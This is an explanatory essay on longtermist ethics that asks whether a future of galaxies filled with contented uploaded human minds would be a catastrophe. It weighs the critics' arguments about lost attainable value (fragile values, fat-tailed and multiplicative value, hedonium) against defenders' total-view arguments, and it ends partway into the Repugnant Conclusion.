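# Would galaxies filled with contented uploaded minds be a catastrophe or an acceptable future?

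## The scenario and the ways of scoring it

The upload future is a hypothetical end state for civilisation in which humanity's descendants turn the matter of every galaxy they can reach into computers that run enormous numbers of contented human minds. Each mind is an upload, meaning that it runs as software and was made by copying the working structure of a particular human brain.

Philosophers discuss the scenario in ethics and in longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. People who agree on every physical detail still disagree about whether it would be good. Some call it one of the greatest losses imaginable, because the same galaxies could have held something far better. Others call it a success, and a third group thinks it would be bad however content the minds are. A fair amount of this disagreement is moral, but some of it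 arises because people picture different versions of the scenario or compare it with different alternatives.

### What an upload is

Making an upload is technically called whole brain emulation, and "emulation" has a narrower meaning than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for producing the same outputs as the original by whatever means, and "emulation" for producing them by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail. Its example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory itself, or report that there wasn't one.

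To make an emulation, researchers would first record a living person's brain activity. After the person died, they would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph the sections and trace every neuron and connection. Then they would build a computer model with the same wiring and tune it until its activity matched the recordings. Methods like these destroy the brain, so the upload could start only after the biological person had died. By autumn 2025 researchers had several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly brain, but no method could record the individual spikes of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

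In the upload future, a computer supplies everything a copied brain experiences. Software computes the signals for the sky, the food and the feeling of a chair, and feeds them to the copied senses. People describe such minds as living "in a box", though the box could contain oceans and cities. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that virtual reality could easily provide close analogues of sensory pleasure, love, knowledge, social connection and achievement, and that its inhabitants need not suffer disease or ageing. They also expect humanlike digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than we do, given enough hardware, so one calendar year could hold thousands of years of experience. People disagree about whether an analogue of achievement is worth as much as achievement itself.

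### How much room there is

The expansion of space limits how far anyone starting from Earth can travel. Because the expansion is speeding up, even light that leaves today will never reach the most distant galaxies. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the boundary at 16.5 billion light years. The region inside it, called the reachable universe in this report, holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 (a one followed by 21 zeros) and 10^23 stars. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe now. *A Map of the Universe* gives a separate count of about 2 × 10^21 stars that our radio signals will ever pass, which is within Ord's range. A middle figure of 10^22 stars is precise enough for the ethical question.

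These are upper limits, which assume that the standard model of cosmology is right and that spacecraft travel at close to the speed of light. The reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed, so ships travelling at a tenth of light speed would reach only a thousandth of the matter. "All the matter" is also generous, because about 98% of it is dark matter and thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either.

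There isn't much hurry to settle other galaxies, though. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, which is one part in five billion of the total. Ord points out that a year's wait would make up for this loss if it improved what civilisation did in each galaxy by the same fraction. So if someone objects that the upload future is a poor use of the galaxies, its defenders can't reply that there was no time to think of a better one.

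Toby Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates how many uploads could exist. If a digital mind needs about 20 watts, as a human brain does, and 1% of a star's output goes to running minds, then a star like the Sun supports about 10^23 of them at once. Multiplying by the number of stars in the Milky Way gives 10^34, and multiplying again by the number of galaxies gives about 10^44. If that population lasts for 10^10 centuries and each life takes a century, the total comes to 10^54 lives. About 100 billion people have lived so far, so there would be some 10^43 future lives for each past one.

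All of those inputs are uncertain. Newberry takes the Milky Way as a typical galaxy and counts only starlight as an energy source, and digital minds might need much less power than brains do. Newberry also reports an earlier estimate by Bostrom of at least 10^58 lives, ten thousand times more. The minimum energy for erasing a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling, so Ord notes that a civilisation could get vastly more computation from the same fuel if it waited over a trillion years before switching its computers on and then ran them very slowly. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may never work reliably in such cold. Which of these figures is right hardly matters for judging the scenario, because on any of them, whatever is good or bad about one contented upload happens an astronomical number of times.

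### Four versions of the scenario

"Galaxies full of contented uploads" describes several different worlds. In the varied version, many different people live in shared societies. They have friends and rivals who are also uploads, they argue, and they presumably have a culture that changes over time. Most people who find the scenario attractive seem to imagine something like this.

The copied version contains one person, or a few, repeated across all the hardware. Anyone with a spare computer can duplicate a program exactly. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running in a second place. If it is the same person, 10^44 copies might amount to a very small population. They also describe how commercial pressure could push a society in this direction without anyone choosing it. Owners can delete a digital worker and immediately replace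 it with a fully trained copy of the newest edition, and those who do will get more work out of the same machines than those who don't.

In the solitary version, each upload lives alone with simulated company. Its apparent spouse, colleagues and old friends are characters that the software generates, with no copied brain behind them. They are like the diary model, but convincing enough that the upload never notices. A solitary life could feel the same, moment for moment, as a life in the varied version.

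In the adjusted version, someone has altered the uploads, rather than their surroundings, so that they are content with whatever they have. This might take very little. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give a digital mind a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, which would be satisfied for a very long time. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how to make the long-term future go well, describes a less contrived case. People might engineer their own preferences, and those of their offspring, so that they feel highly satisfied in circumstances that are mediocre compared with what they could have had. Their contentment would be sincere, but it would be almost no evidence of whether their circumstances were good.

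The versions can combine. The bleakest combination is 10^44 copies of one cheerful person, each alone and unable to want anything else. Someone could welcome the varied version and be appalled by this one without contradicting themselves.

Much depends on what a person thinks makes a life go well. If only conscious experience counts, a solitary life that feels the same as a shared one is just as good for the person living it. If what matters is getting what you want, the adjusted version does well, provided that wants somebody else installed count. If friendship and knowledge matter for their own sake, the solitary upload is missing something important without knowing it. Forethought similarly says that a society of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a great diversity of happy engineered drones.

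### Three yardsticks and a way to measure

Even for a single version of the scenario, "good" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the upload future is better than an empty universe. This is probably true if uploads are conscious and their lives are worth living, though the comparison assumes that nobody else would have used the galaxies for something good.

A second bar is that the upload future is better than life today. The comparison can be between single lives, asking whether an upload is better off than a typical person now. If we compare the two worlds as wholes instead, anyone who thinks that more good lives make a better world may prefer the upload future for its numbers alone. Today's world contains war, poverty and a great deal of animal suffering, so this bar isn't very high either.

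The third bar is that the upload future comes close to the best that humanity could have achieved. A future could easily pass the first two bars and still fall short of this one by a factor of a thousand. When one person calls the upload future wonderful and another calls it a disaster, they may be using different bars, and both may be correct.

The third comparison requires measuring how much better one future is than another, which Forethought does with gambles. The best future is exactly twice as good as the upload future if a coin toss between the best future and near-term extinction is just as good as getting the upload future for certain. If the coin toss is better, the best future is more than twice as good.

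To turn this into a scale, Forethought gives extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1. "Best feasible" means the future humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how they might go, so it isn't a fantasy of perfection. Now adjust the odds. Suppose that the upload future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and probability 1 − *p* of extinction. Its value is then

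*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*.

A mostly-great future is one that scores above 0.5, and a near-best future scores above 0.9.

The same method works for people who think the upload future is worse than extinction. They can ask how likely the best feasible future would have to be for them to choose a gamble between it and the upload future over certain extinction. If the lowest chance they would accept is *q*, the upload future has the value −*q*/(1 − *q*). Someone who would need even odds values it at −1, which means it is as bad as the best feasible future is good.

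Under this definition, dramatic claims about lost value imply preferences that are hard to accept. Suppose a critic says that the upload future would lose 99% of all attainable value. Its value on this scale is then 0.01, so the critic must prefer a gamble with a 2% chance of the best feasible future and a 98% chance of extinction over a guarantee of galaxies full of happy people. I suspect many people who like the critic's claim would refuse the gamble. Forethought admits that its own view, on which many wonderful-seeming futures score below one half, is not intuitively obvious when put in these terms.

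A person might also refuse the gamble because extinction seems too awful to risk at any odds. The scale defines value by choices between gambles, so its scores can't separate this caution about risk from a high opinion of the upload future. It also assumes that a person can rank every pair of prospects consistently. Someone who thinks a universe of uploads and a universe of wild nature aren't comparable can't give a score.

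### When a happy future counts as a catastrophe

An "existential catastrophe", in the technical sense, doesn't require any deaths, though the word "catastrophe" suggests them. When Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, his definition covered both the annihilation of intelligent life originating on Earth and anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later version kept both parts and referred to the potential for "desirable future development".

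Bostrom also divided existential catastrophes into classes. The class relevant to uploads is "flawed realization", in which humanity survives and reaches technological maturity, roughly the ability to do nearly everything physics allows, but in a badly and irreparably flawed way. Humanity then achieves only a small part of the value it could have. A civilisation that used every galaxy for the wrong thing would fit this description, even if it never had a war or a famine.

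Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives a shorter definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction, unrecoverable collapse and what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives but is stuck in a form with "little or no value". Ord sorts dystopias by who wants them, and *Dystopia*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, explains the three types. Nobody may want the dystopia, as when each person acts sensibly but the combined result is terrible for all. Some may want it and force it on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Or most of the inhabitants may want it. The entry's example of this last type is a world that has handed everything over to uploads or AI agents, whose busy and brilliant society turns out to have no conscious members.

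Contented uploads would want their world too, so if the upload future is a dystopia at all, it is a desired one. If its value is 0.05 on the scale above and nobody can ever change it, humanity has permanently lost 95% of the value it could have had. That is an existential catastrophe under both Bostrom's definition and Ord's, even though every inhabitant is happy. The EA Forum entry draws a similar conclusion about a world where everyone forever enjoys the life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. For a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, making that world permanent could count as a dystopia, because worlds designed for positive experience would contain so much more happiness.

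Some would say that this stretches the word too far, and Ord's phrasing gives them some support. *The Precipice* describes the dystopia as a "terrible form" of civilisation, which is an odd description of 10^44 happy people. The upload future has "little" value only in comparison with something better. The definitions also don't specify how large the loss has to be. A permanent upload future worth 0.05 seems to qualify and one worth 0.9 clearly doesn't, but reasonable people could disagree about one worth 0.4. If the uploads could still change course, their potential would remain, so there would be no catastrophe yet, whatever the score.

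Definitions of existential catastrophe also differ on what has to be lost. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions and distinguishes a loss of potential from a loss of expected value, which is the average over all the ways things might go, weighted by their probability. An upload future can be a catastrophe by the first measure and an improvement by the second. Suppose a civilisation has a 90% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 10% chance of the best feasible future, worth 1, so its expected value is 0.1. It then settles permanently into an upload future worth 0.3. It has lost most of its potential, because the best it can hope for has dropped from 1 to 0.3, but its expected value has tripled.

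### Seven classes of outcome

In 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who both worked on the dangers of advanced AI, published a finer set of categories. Two of the boundaries between categories are set by versions of the upload future. Both involve filling the part of the universe we could reach with "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

| Class | What belongs in it |
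|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak Utopia | Less than 95%, but at least as good as computers running glorious merely-human civilisations, where people have more satisfying lives and far fewer bad things happen for no reason |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as computers running lives like those of a typical, fairly happy person of 2022 |
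| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good, no worse than an empty universe, and with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but well short of the worst possible |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows |

A varied upload future with lives about as good as a happy life today is on the lower edge of Pretty Good. If its societies are much better than ours, it moves up to Weak Utopia. The other versions are harder to place. For Pretty Good, Soares and Bensinger require lives as good *and meaningful* as those of 2022, so someone who finds no meaning in a life among simulated friends could rate the solitary version Conscious Meh, and might rate the adjusted one the same way. They don't specify whether the lives have to differ from one another, so the copied version's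 place is unclear.

The class names are easy to misread. Only Strong Utopia is defined by a percentage. The lower limits of Weak Utopia and Pretty Good are set by examples, and the lower limit of both Meh classes is an empty universe, so a Pretty Good future could be worth 0.5 on the gamble scale or one part in a billion. The label describes how the lives compare with ours but doesn't indicate how much humanity gave up to get them.

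Soares's own estimates show how much these ways of scoring can differ. In one case, humanity never builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and escapes conquest by aliens. Soares's rough odds for this case work out to about 68% for Weak Utopia and 14% for Strong Utopia, which is very optimistic by most standards. Soares still called the scenario "a huge tragedy, relative to how good the future could go".

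## The view that it is a catastrophe because most attainable value is lost

People who think the upload future would be a catastrophe usually accept that contented uploads have good lives, but they believe an enormous amount of further value would be lost. Without that loss, it is hard to see how the future could be both a probable utopia and a huge tragedy, as Soares judges it to be.

### Losing one part of value

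The case starts with the idea that humans value many different things, and that a future missing just one of them can lose nearly all its value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues for this in *Value is Fragile* (2009) by imagining minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind that never got bored could spend the rest of time replaying one perfected experience. A mind that didn't care whether its feelings were about something real could feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend when it had done neither. A machine that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He thinks that more than one of these values, though not every one, is so important that losing it would lose nearly everything.

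A common analogy is dialing a phone number. If you get nine of the ten digits right, you don't reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

Yudkowsky was describing a different scenario, in which an AI with no detailed connection to human values turns everything into paperclips. A faithful copy of a human brain, by contrast, gets bored and wants real friends, just as the original did. Yudkowsky also lists what most of us would want from a distant civilisation: conscious beings who enjoy their lives, don't repeat one experience forever, care about more than pleasant feelings, and learn, discover and choose freely. The varied version of the upload future has all of this. The solitary version lacks real friends, the copied version does badly if repetition destroys value, and the value of the adjusted version depends on which desires somebody removed.

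The argument still has some force against the varied version, because the inhabitants' values can differ from the values used to decide how to fill the galaxies. Suppose a committee fills the universe with contented humans because contentment and humanity were the two things it knew how to specify. Every upload would have the full range of human values, including curiosity about other kinds of mind, but their world would serve only a few of those values. Yudkowsky hopes for a future full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and a universe of 10^44 people like us would not contain them.

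*Value is Fragile* doesn't settle whether the omission ruins the future or only makes it somewhat worse. The essay relies heavily on the reader's reaction to its examples, and it's much easier to feel that an endless replay is worth very little than to feel the same about happy, free and varied human societies with no other kinds of mind. To show that such a universe loses most of its value, someone has to argue that the missing minds would have been much better off than we are, or much better in some other way.

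### Minds better than ours

Soares defends this view, arguing that holding intelligence at the human level closes off "a huge fraction of potential value". He thinks the best future would "probably look unrecognizably alien", because people would build, become and befriend new sorts of minds that realise our ideals better than present brains can. He compares human working memory, which has fewer than ten slots, with a mind that could attend to millions of complex thoughts at once and to the relations among them.

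His full odds for the case without superintelligence or alien conquest are these:

| Class of outcome | Odds | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 10 | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | 50 | 68% |
| Pretty Good | 2 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | 5 | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | 5 | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1 | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | about 0 | under 0.5% |

Soares calls the numbers very rough, unstable and "off-the-cuff". They also seem inconsistent with another of his guesses, that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse. A 14% chance of getting at least 95% of the potential value is worth at least 0.13 of the maximum, which is less than one order of magnitude below it. One way to reconcile the two is to include his 80% estimate that aliens, or an AI they built, would eventually take over from a humanity without superintelligence, which cuts the 0.13 to about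 0.03.

The odds describe what people of human intelligence would manage to do with the stars, not what the upload future is worth. In the good branches, Soares expects enormous numbers of ordinary humans, collaborating very slowly, to work out much of what a superintelligence would have. A civilisation that fills every galaxy with contented people and stops there has given up trying to work those things out.

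The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for the gap depends less on intelligence. He starts with peak experiences, the moments of love, beauty or joy when life seems far better than a person knew it could be. They fade quickly and are hard to remember properly, but Carlsmith treats them as close to proof that life can be at least that good.

Carlsmith then considers the human brain, which produces our best moments. It has about 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at hundreds of metres per second at most. None of these figures is near a physical limit. Small changes in chemistry already make a dramatic difference to how good a person's life feels, and the differences in brain structure and cell count between ants and mice, or between monkeys and us, are small compared with what's possible. Carlsmith concludes that a long and careful exploration of other designs would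 find states with much more of whatever makes our best moments good, and probably some good states unlike anything a creature on Earth has felt.

There is a little evidence that even among humans, the best experiences are far better than the rest. Forethought quotes Dostoevsky, who wrote that a person could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. Taken literally, and assuming the bliss lasted five seconds, this makes it about 60 million times better per second than ordinary life. Forethought thinks he was probably exaggerating. It also reports a survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That is a large gap between the top two, though intensity isn't the same as value and nobody can measure either one well.

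But the scenario doesn't limit uploads to mild contentment. Engineers who control a brain's simulated chemistry could give it far more of the best states that humans have ever had. This would close part of the gap without changing the basic design of the mind. Carlsmith has to extrapolate for the rest of the gap, between the best states a human brain can have and the best any mind can have.

Carlsmith thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that our values are small. Even if the space of possible minds is as vast as he says, humans might not value, or be able to value, anything so different from what they have now. In that case the upload future might lose very little. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a LessWrong post that summarises Forethought's essay, makes a similar suggestion, that a universe of computers running intelligent minds, each in its own fantasy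 realm, may be what minds like ours mean by "best".

### Few uses of matter come close to the best

In their Forethought essay, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill explain the gap in terms of resources. On a linear view, the value attainable grows in proportion to the resources used, and each region of space contributes separately to the total. So there must be some arrangement of matter that yields the most value per unit, and the best future repeats it as many times as possible. Nobody knows what that arrangement is. It could be a planet whose history spans an epoch, or a brief, simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

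Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of different uses of matter is fat-tailed, meaning a few uses are worth vastly more than the typical one. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all follow this pattern. If uses of matter do too, only a tiny share of them yield even half as much value as the best.

Suppose the reachable universe contains *R* units of resources. A unit spent on human uploads yields 1 unit of value, and a unit spent on the best thing yields 100. If the best feasible future uses nearly everything in the best way, the upload future scores

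*R* / 100*R* = 0.01.

If a future of contented uploads has a hundredth of the value of the best feasible future, it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction. On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, getting uploads instead of the best future loses 0.99, and going extinct loses 1. Anyone who accepts the factor of 100 should therefore regard the two losses as nearly the same size.

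On the same numbers, a small concession would help a lot. If the civilisation gave one galaxy in a hundred to the best use and kept uploads in the rest, its score would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, twice what it would be with uploads everywhere. An even split would score 0.505. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, an essay on the EA Forum, similarly argues that losing half of the future's value by using only half of space well is as bad as a one-half chance of extinction. The critic therefore objects to giving uploads *all* the galaxies, since giving them a few billion would lose relatively little value.

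A linear view only ranks outcomes, so someone can accept these comparisons and still follow a rule against staking everything on a slim chance, as MacAskill (2025) notes in *Better Futures*, the collection that includes the Moorhouse essay. But *Better Futures* also concedes that rating the slim chance so highly seems intuitively wrong. This is one motive for bounded views, which put an upper limit on total value. On these views, a vast number of uploads might approach the limit however inefficient each one is.

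The fat-tail argument also doesn't establish where uploads fall in the distribution. Nearly all possible uses of matter are worth roughly nothing, as MacAskill says, so a use chosen at random would almost certainly be poor. But human uploads aren't a random choice, and a happy person is already far out in the tail compared with rock, gas and paperclips. The shape of the distribution doesn't determine whether the best arrangement is twice as good as a happy person or a million times as good. If it is twice as good, the upload future scores 0.5, which is the threshold for a mostly-great future.

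The stronger reason to expect a large factor is that evolution shaped the human brain to keep a body alive and reproducing. It would be a strange coincidence if the same design were also close to the best way of turning energy into value. This makes a gap likely but doesn't establish how large it is.

Forethought replies that if you merely suspect the distribution is fat-tailed, your expected distribution is fat-tailed too. But whether this implies a near-total loss depends on which quantity you hold fixed. Suppose you think it equally likely that uploads are the best possible use of matter and that something else is 1,000 times better. If you set the value of an upload at 1, the best use is worth 500.5 on average, and uploads yield about 0.2% of that. If you instead set the value of the best use at 1, uploads are worth 1 on the first hypothesis and 0.001 on the second. Their average is then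 just over 0.5, which makes for a mostly-great future.

The first calculation seems right if you know what an upload's life is worth and are unsure how much better other things could be. If you are unsure what has value at all, you have no fixed unit to start from. Forethought discusses this problem elsewhere in the essay and calls comparisons between moral theories "very thorny".

### Value as a product of factors

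In Forethought's other mechanism, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In the toy model, each factor is drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product of *N* factors averages 1/2^*N*, or about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, a future better than 75% of the others reaches only 0.034, and one better than 99.9% reaches 0.48.

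Dividing these raw products by the value of the best feasible future puts them on the gamble scale. If that value is 0.48, the 75th-percentile future scores 0.034/0.48, or about 0.07. Forethought's official definition uses the 99.99th percentile, where the product is about 0.64, which lowers the score to about 0.05. Under either definition, a future better than three quarters of the possible futures loses more than 90% of the attainable value.

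A high average can hide a failure of this kind. If the varied upload future scores 0.9 each for happiness, freedom, cultural variety and real relationships, but 0.05 for the range of minds it contains, the average is 0.73 and the product is 0.03. A critic who multiplies the scores could therefore agree with almost everything a defender says about the uploads' lives and still reject their world.

Forethought uses history to argue that serious moral flaws are normal and often hard to notice. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid rank, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. Today, tens of billions of farmed animals a year live miserable lives. An upload civilisation might have flaws of its own, such as ending a person's life every time it stops a program, or burning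 fuel now that could have supported far more computation once the universe was colder. Its inhabitants could be perfectly happy without suspecting that anything was wrong.

Some factors clearly do multiply. On the total view, a population's value is the number of lives times the average wellbeing, so if either is tiny, the total is tiny. If nothing matters without consciousness, consciousness multiplies everything else. Forethought also suggests that if someone's life is going well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain, their wellbeing might be closer to the median person's than to that of someone whose life is going equally well without the problem.

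Other goods, such as variety, seem to add to the total instead of multiplying it. A happy, free society with little variety is worse than one with a lot, but it isn't obviously worth next to nothing. The range of minds in a civilisation seems more like variety than like consciousness. If it also adds to the total, the upload future in the example keeps most of its score.

Even someone who insists on multiplying can avoid the bleak numbers. Take the fifth root of the product of five factors, which is their geometric mean. A zero anywhere still wipes out everything, but the upload example now scores about 0.5 instead of 0.03. The assumption that the factors are independent matters a lot too. A civilisation wise enough to get one thing right is probably more likely to get the next thing right. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* accepts that correlation can raise the expected value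 dramatically without improving the average of any single factor. The extreme case, where all five factors are always equal, is easy to calculate:

| Assumption about the five factors | Average value | 75th percentile | 99.9th percentile | 75th as a share of 99.9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.034 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Always equal, multiplied | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.995 | 0.24 |
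| Independent, geometric mean | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.59 |

A fairly good future loses 93% of the attainable value in the first row and 41% in the last. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between the rows.

The number of factors is also arbitrary. Splitting happiness into two independent factors, say intensity and duration, halves the average value of the future. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique of the series, says that with hundreds of factors the average future could have 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one, and in the toy model about 66 would be enough. The critique also objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out every future that is worse than nothing. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because two negatives multiply to a positive, so a world with two horrible flaws would come out as good.

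So the model is best used to illustrate how one flaw *could* eliminate nearly all value. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it might be, then moved closer to 10%, and later settled on 5–10%. These estimates are for futures in general, but even the highest implies a loss of about 90%. MacAskill works through a case with an 80% chance of survival and surviving futures worth 10% of the best. Removing all risk of extinction would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

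### Pleasure without people

A hedonist who holds the total view should be among the harshest critics of the upload future, even though the uploads have plenty of pleasant experience. Hedonists think that only pleasant and unpleasant experience matters, and uploads are not the most efficient way to produce the pleasant kind. Hedonium, a word Carl Shulman introduced in 2012, is matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and there is no reason to expect it to resemble a human being. An upload uses its 20 watts to remember its school days, follow conversations and keep its balance. A designer who wanted only pleasure would delete any function that didn't produce enough pleasure to justify the energy it used. If the result felt ten times as much pleasure as an upload and ran on a tenth of the power, it would be 100 times as efficient, and the upload future would score 0.01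 again.

This argument assumes that strong pleasure doesn't require a rich mind. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to know whether deep enjoyment takes memory, language and a sense of self. If it does, the most efficient design for producing pleasure might be fairly human.

People with an objective-list theory, who count friendship, knowledge and beauty as good in themselves, would be horrified by hedonium. Forethought describes a future of "happiness machines" that are blissful but have no meaningful autonomy or growth, and on an objective-list theory this future could lose almost everything of value. People with this theory can also find the upload future wasteful, if larger minds could have deeper friendships and understanding than ours. Those who do agree with the hedonists that filling the galaxies with uploads would be a huge mistake, but each group thinks the same of the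 future the other would prefer.

Critics who disagree about the ideal population size can still agree that the uploads would lose most attainable value. On the total view, the ideal might be vast numbers of minds that each use very little energy and have less wellbeing than an upload. A critical-level view counts only the wellbeing in a life above some positive threshold. Suppose the threshold is 9, an upload's life is worth 10, and a better mind's life is worth 20 but takes twice the energy. The upload contributes 1, and the better mind contributes 11, or 5.5 per upload's worth of energy. The total view ranks the two as equally efficient, but on the critical-level view the uploads lose more than four fifths of the attainable value.

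On linear views, uploads are a poor compromise among these people. If the hedonists filled half the galaxies with hedonium and the objective-list theorists filled the other half with their larger minds, each side would get about 0.5 by its own measure, provided that neither thinks the other's half is actively bad. That is 50 times what the upload future gives the hedonist in the example above.

This agreement has limits. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026), Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, which holds that great futures have recognisably human values and that a future run by other kinds of mind might seem empty of what we care about. Someone who holds this view and thinks that human lives carry those values would not want hedonium or planet-sized minds, and could see the varied upload future as close to the best available.

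### A loss with no victims

A defender of the upload future can also reply that the shortfall makes nobody worse off. The uploads are happy, and the stranger and better minds that might have used their galaxies never exist, so they can't miss out. If one outcome can be worse than another only by being worse for someone, the shortfall isn't a loss.

Philosophers call this a person-affecting principle, and a well-known difficulty with it is that large decisions change who comes to exist. A serious climate policy would alter where people live and whom they meet, and after enough generations the population would consist of different people. If we ruin the climate instead, the people born into the ruined world can't say we made them worse off, because they would never have been born under the other policy. Most of us think ruining it would be wrong anyway.

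The principle also prevents the defender from saying that the upload future beats an empty universe because it is good for the people who live there. If never existing is no loss to the better minds, it would have been no loss to the uploads either.

A more careful defender could say that we have duties to whoever comes after us, just as an engineer owes a safe bridge to whoever crosses it. These duties concern how well our successors live, regardless of how many there are. This would weaken the hedonist's complaint insofar as it is about fitting more minds into each galaxy. But it would not weaken Carlsmith's argument, because whoever came after us could have had a much better life than an upload has.

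A few of the uploads might even have an ordinary grievance. Every upload starts as a copy of a particular person. If the copy counts as the same person, that person existed before anyone decided how to use the galaxies, and might have grown into something wiser and more alive than a human being. If somebody prevented this, the person is worse off than they could have been, however content they feel. But only about 100 billion people have ever lived, so these grievances can't add up to a loss on the scale of 20 billion galaxies.

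Critics can probably answer best by conceding that the upload future has no victims and saying that they call it a "catastrophe" only in comparison with the better futures that were attainable. They can then use the word without feeling sorry for anyone who lives in that future. Moorhouse warns that a future given a tiny score can sound barren, even though its joy, freedom and discovery would be entirely real and could far exceed everything good that has happened so far.

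## The view that good lives in vast numbers make a good future

Defenders of the upload future start with the individual lives. In the varied version, someone might have work she likes, friends who occasionally annoy her, and no risk of cancer or dementia. Most people would be delighted to learn that their granddaughter would live like this. Newberry estimates that there would be about 10^54 such lives, and it's hard to name a point at which adding one more would make the future worse.

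Defenders of this view can accept the critics' arithmetic, because a future that scores only 0.01 could still contain 10^43 good lives for every human life so far. If the realistic alternatives are extinction or a few billion people on one planet, it seems bizarre to call such a future a catastrophe.

But they do need a standard for calling a life good, and they need to say who sets it.

### Whose standards decide

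An exchange on LessWrong about uploading and utilitarianism shows why this view is awkward. One participant suggested that uploads could be "super fulfilled" doing all sorts of things, since software could raise their default level of happiness. Another asked why, in that case, we shouldn't "stack 'em in boxes", which would leave room for more people. This commenter expected readers to recoil and called the reaction provincial, because the people in the boxes would think they were having the most wonderful life possible. The commenter said that an AI that filled the universe with them would be "a smashing success" for a utilitarian who wants everyone to have whatever they happen to like. Yet the same commenter wouldn't call it a friendly AI, meaning one that reliably acts on human values, so the greatest success might come from not building a friendly AI.

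The commenter is using two standards at once. The inhabitants think the boxes are wonderful, and the people who would build the AI think they're awful. Defenders of the upload future have a decent reason to side with the inhabitants, which is that people have often been sure that strangers with odd customs couldn't be living well. A devout farmer from the year 1300 would probably find a modern city horrifying, and few of its residents would take that as evidence that their lives are bad.

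Judging a future by whether its inhabitants approve of it is harder when somebody also chooses who the inhabitants are. If approval is what makes a future good, a builder can guarantee success by creating only people who approve. Approval also doesn't help rank two futures that contain different people, since each population might prefer its own. Nor can it establish that the upload future is better than an empty universe, which has nobody to ask.

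A defender therefore has to claim both that the uploads are good judges of how well their own lives are going and that the world is better for having more such lives. An upload can't establish the second claim by reporting that it is happy. The other participant in the LessWrong exchange made roughly this point, granting that people might be content in boxes but doubting that anyone has to want as many such people as possible. Whoever compares the futures has to judge that more such lives are better, and also that we should defer to the inhabitants at all. Someone who calls the critics provincial is also applying a standard from this century, though a more permissive one.

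### Adding up the lives

On the total view, every life worth living makes the world better, and the size of the improvement doesn't depend on how many other people there are. The upload future is then far better than either an empty universe or a small, happy Earth. If 10 billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, that makes 10^17 lives. The upload future has 10^37 times as many, so even if lives on Earth were a thousand times better than the uploads' lives, the uploads' total wellbeing would still be 10^34 times as great.

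The same reasoning leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population is better on the total view, even if everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The varied upload future doesn't depend on this conclusion directly, because its inhabitants have happy lives. But anyone who defends that future solely by its total welfare would have to prefer the larger population of barely worthwhile lives if given that choice.

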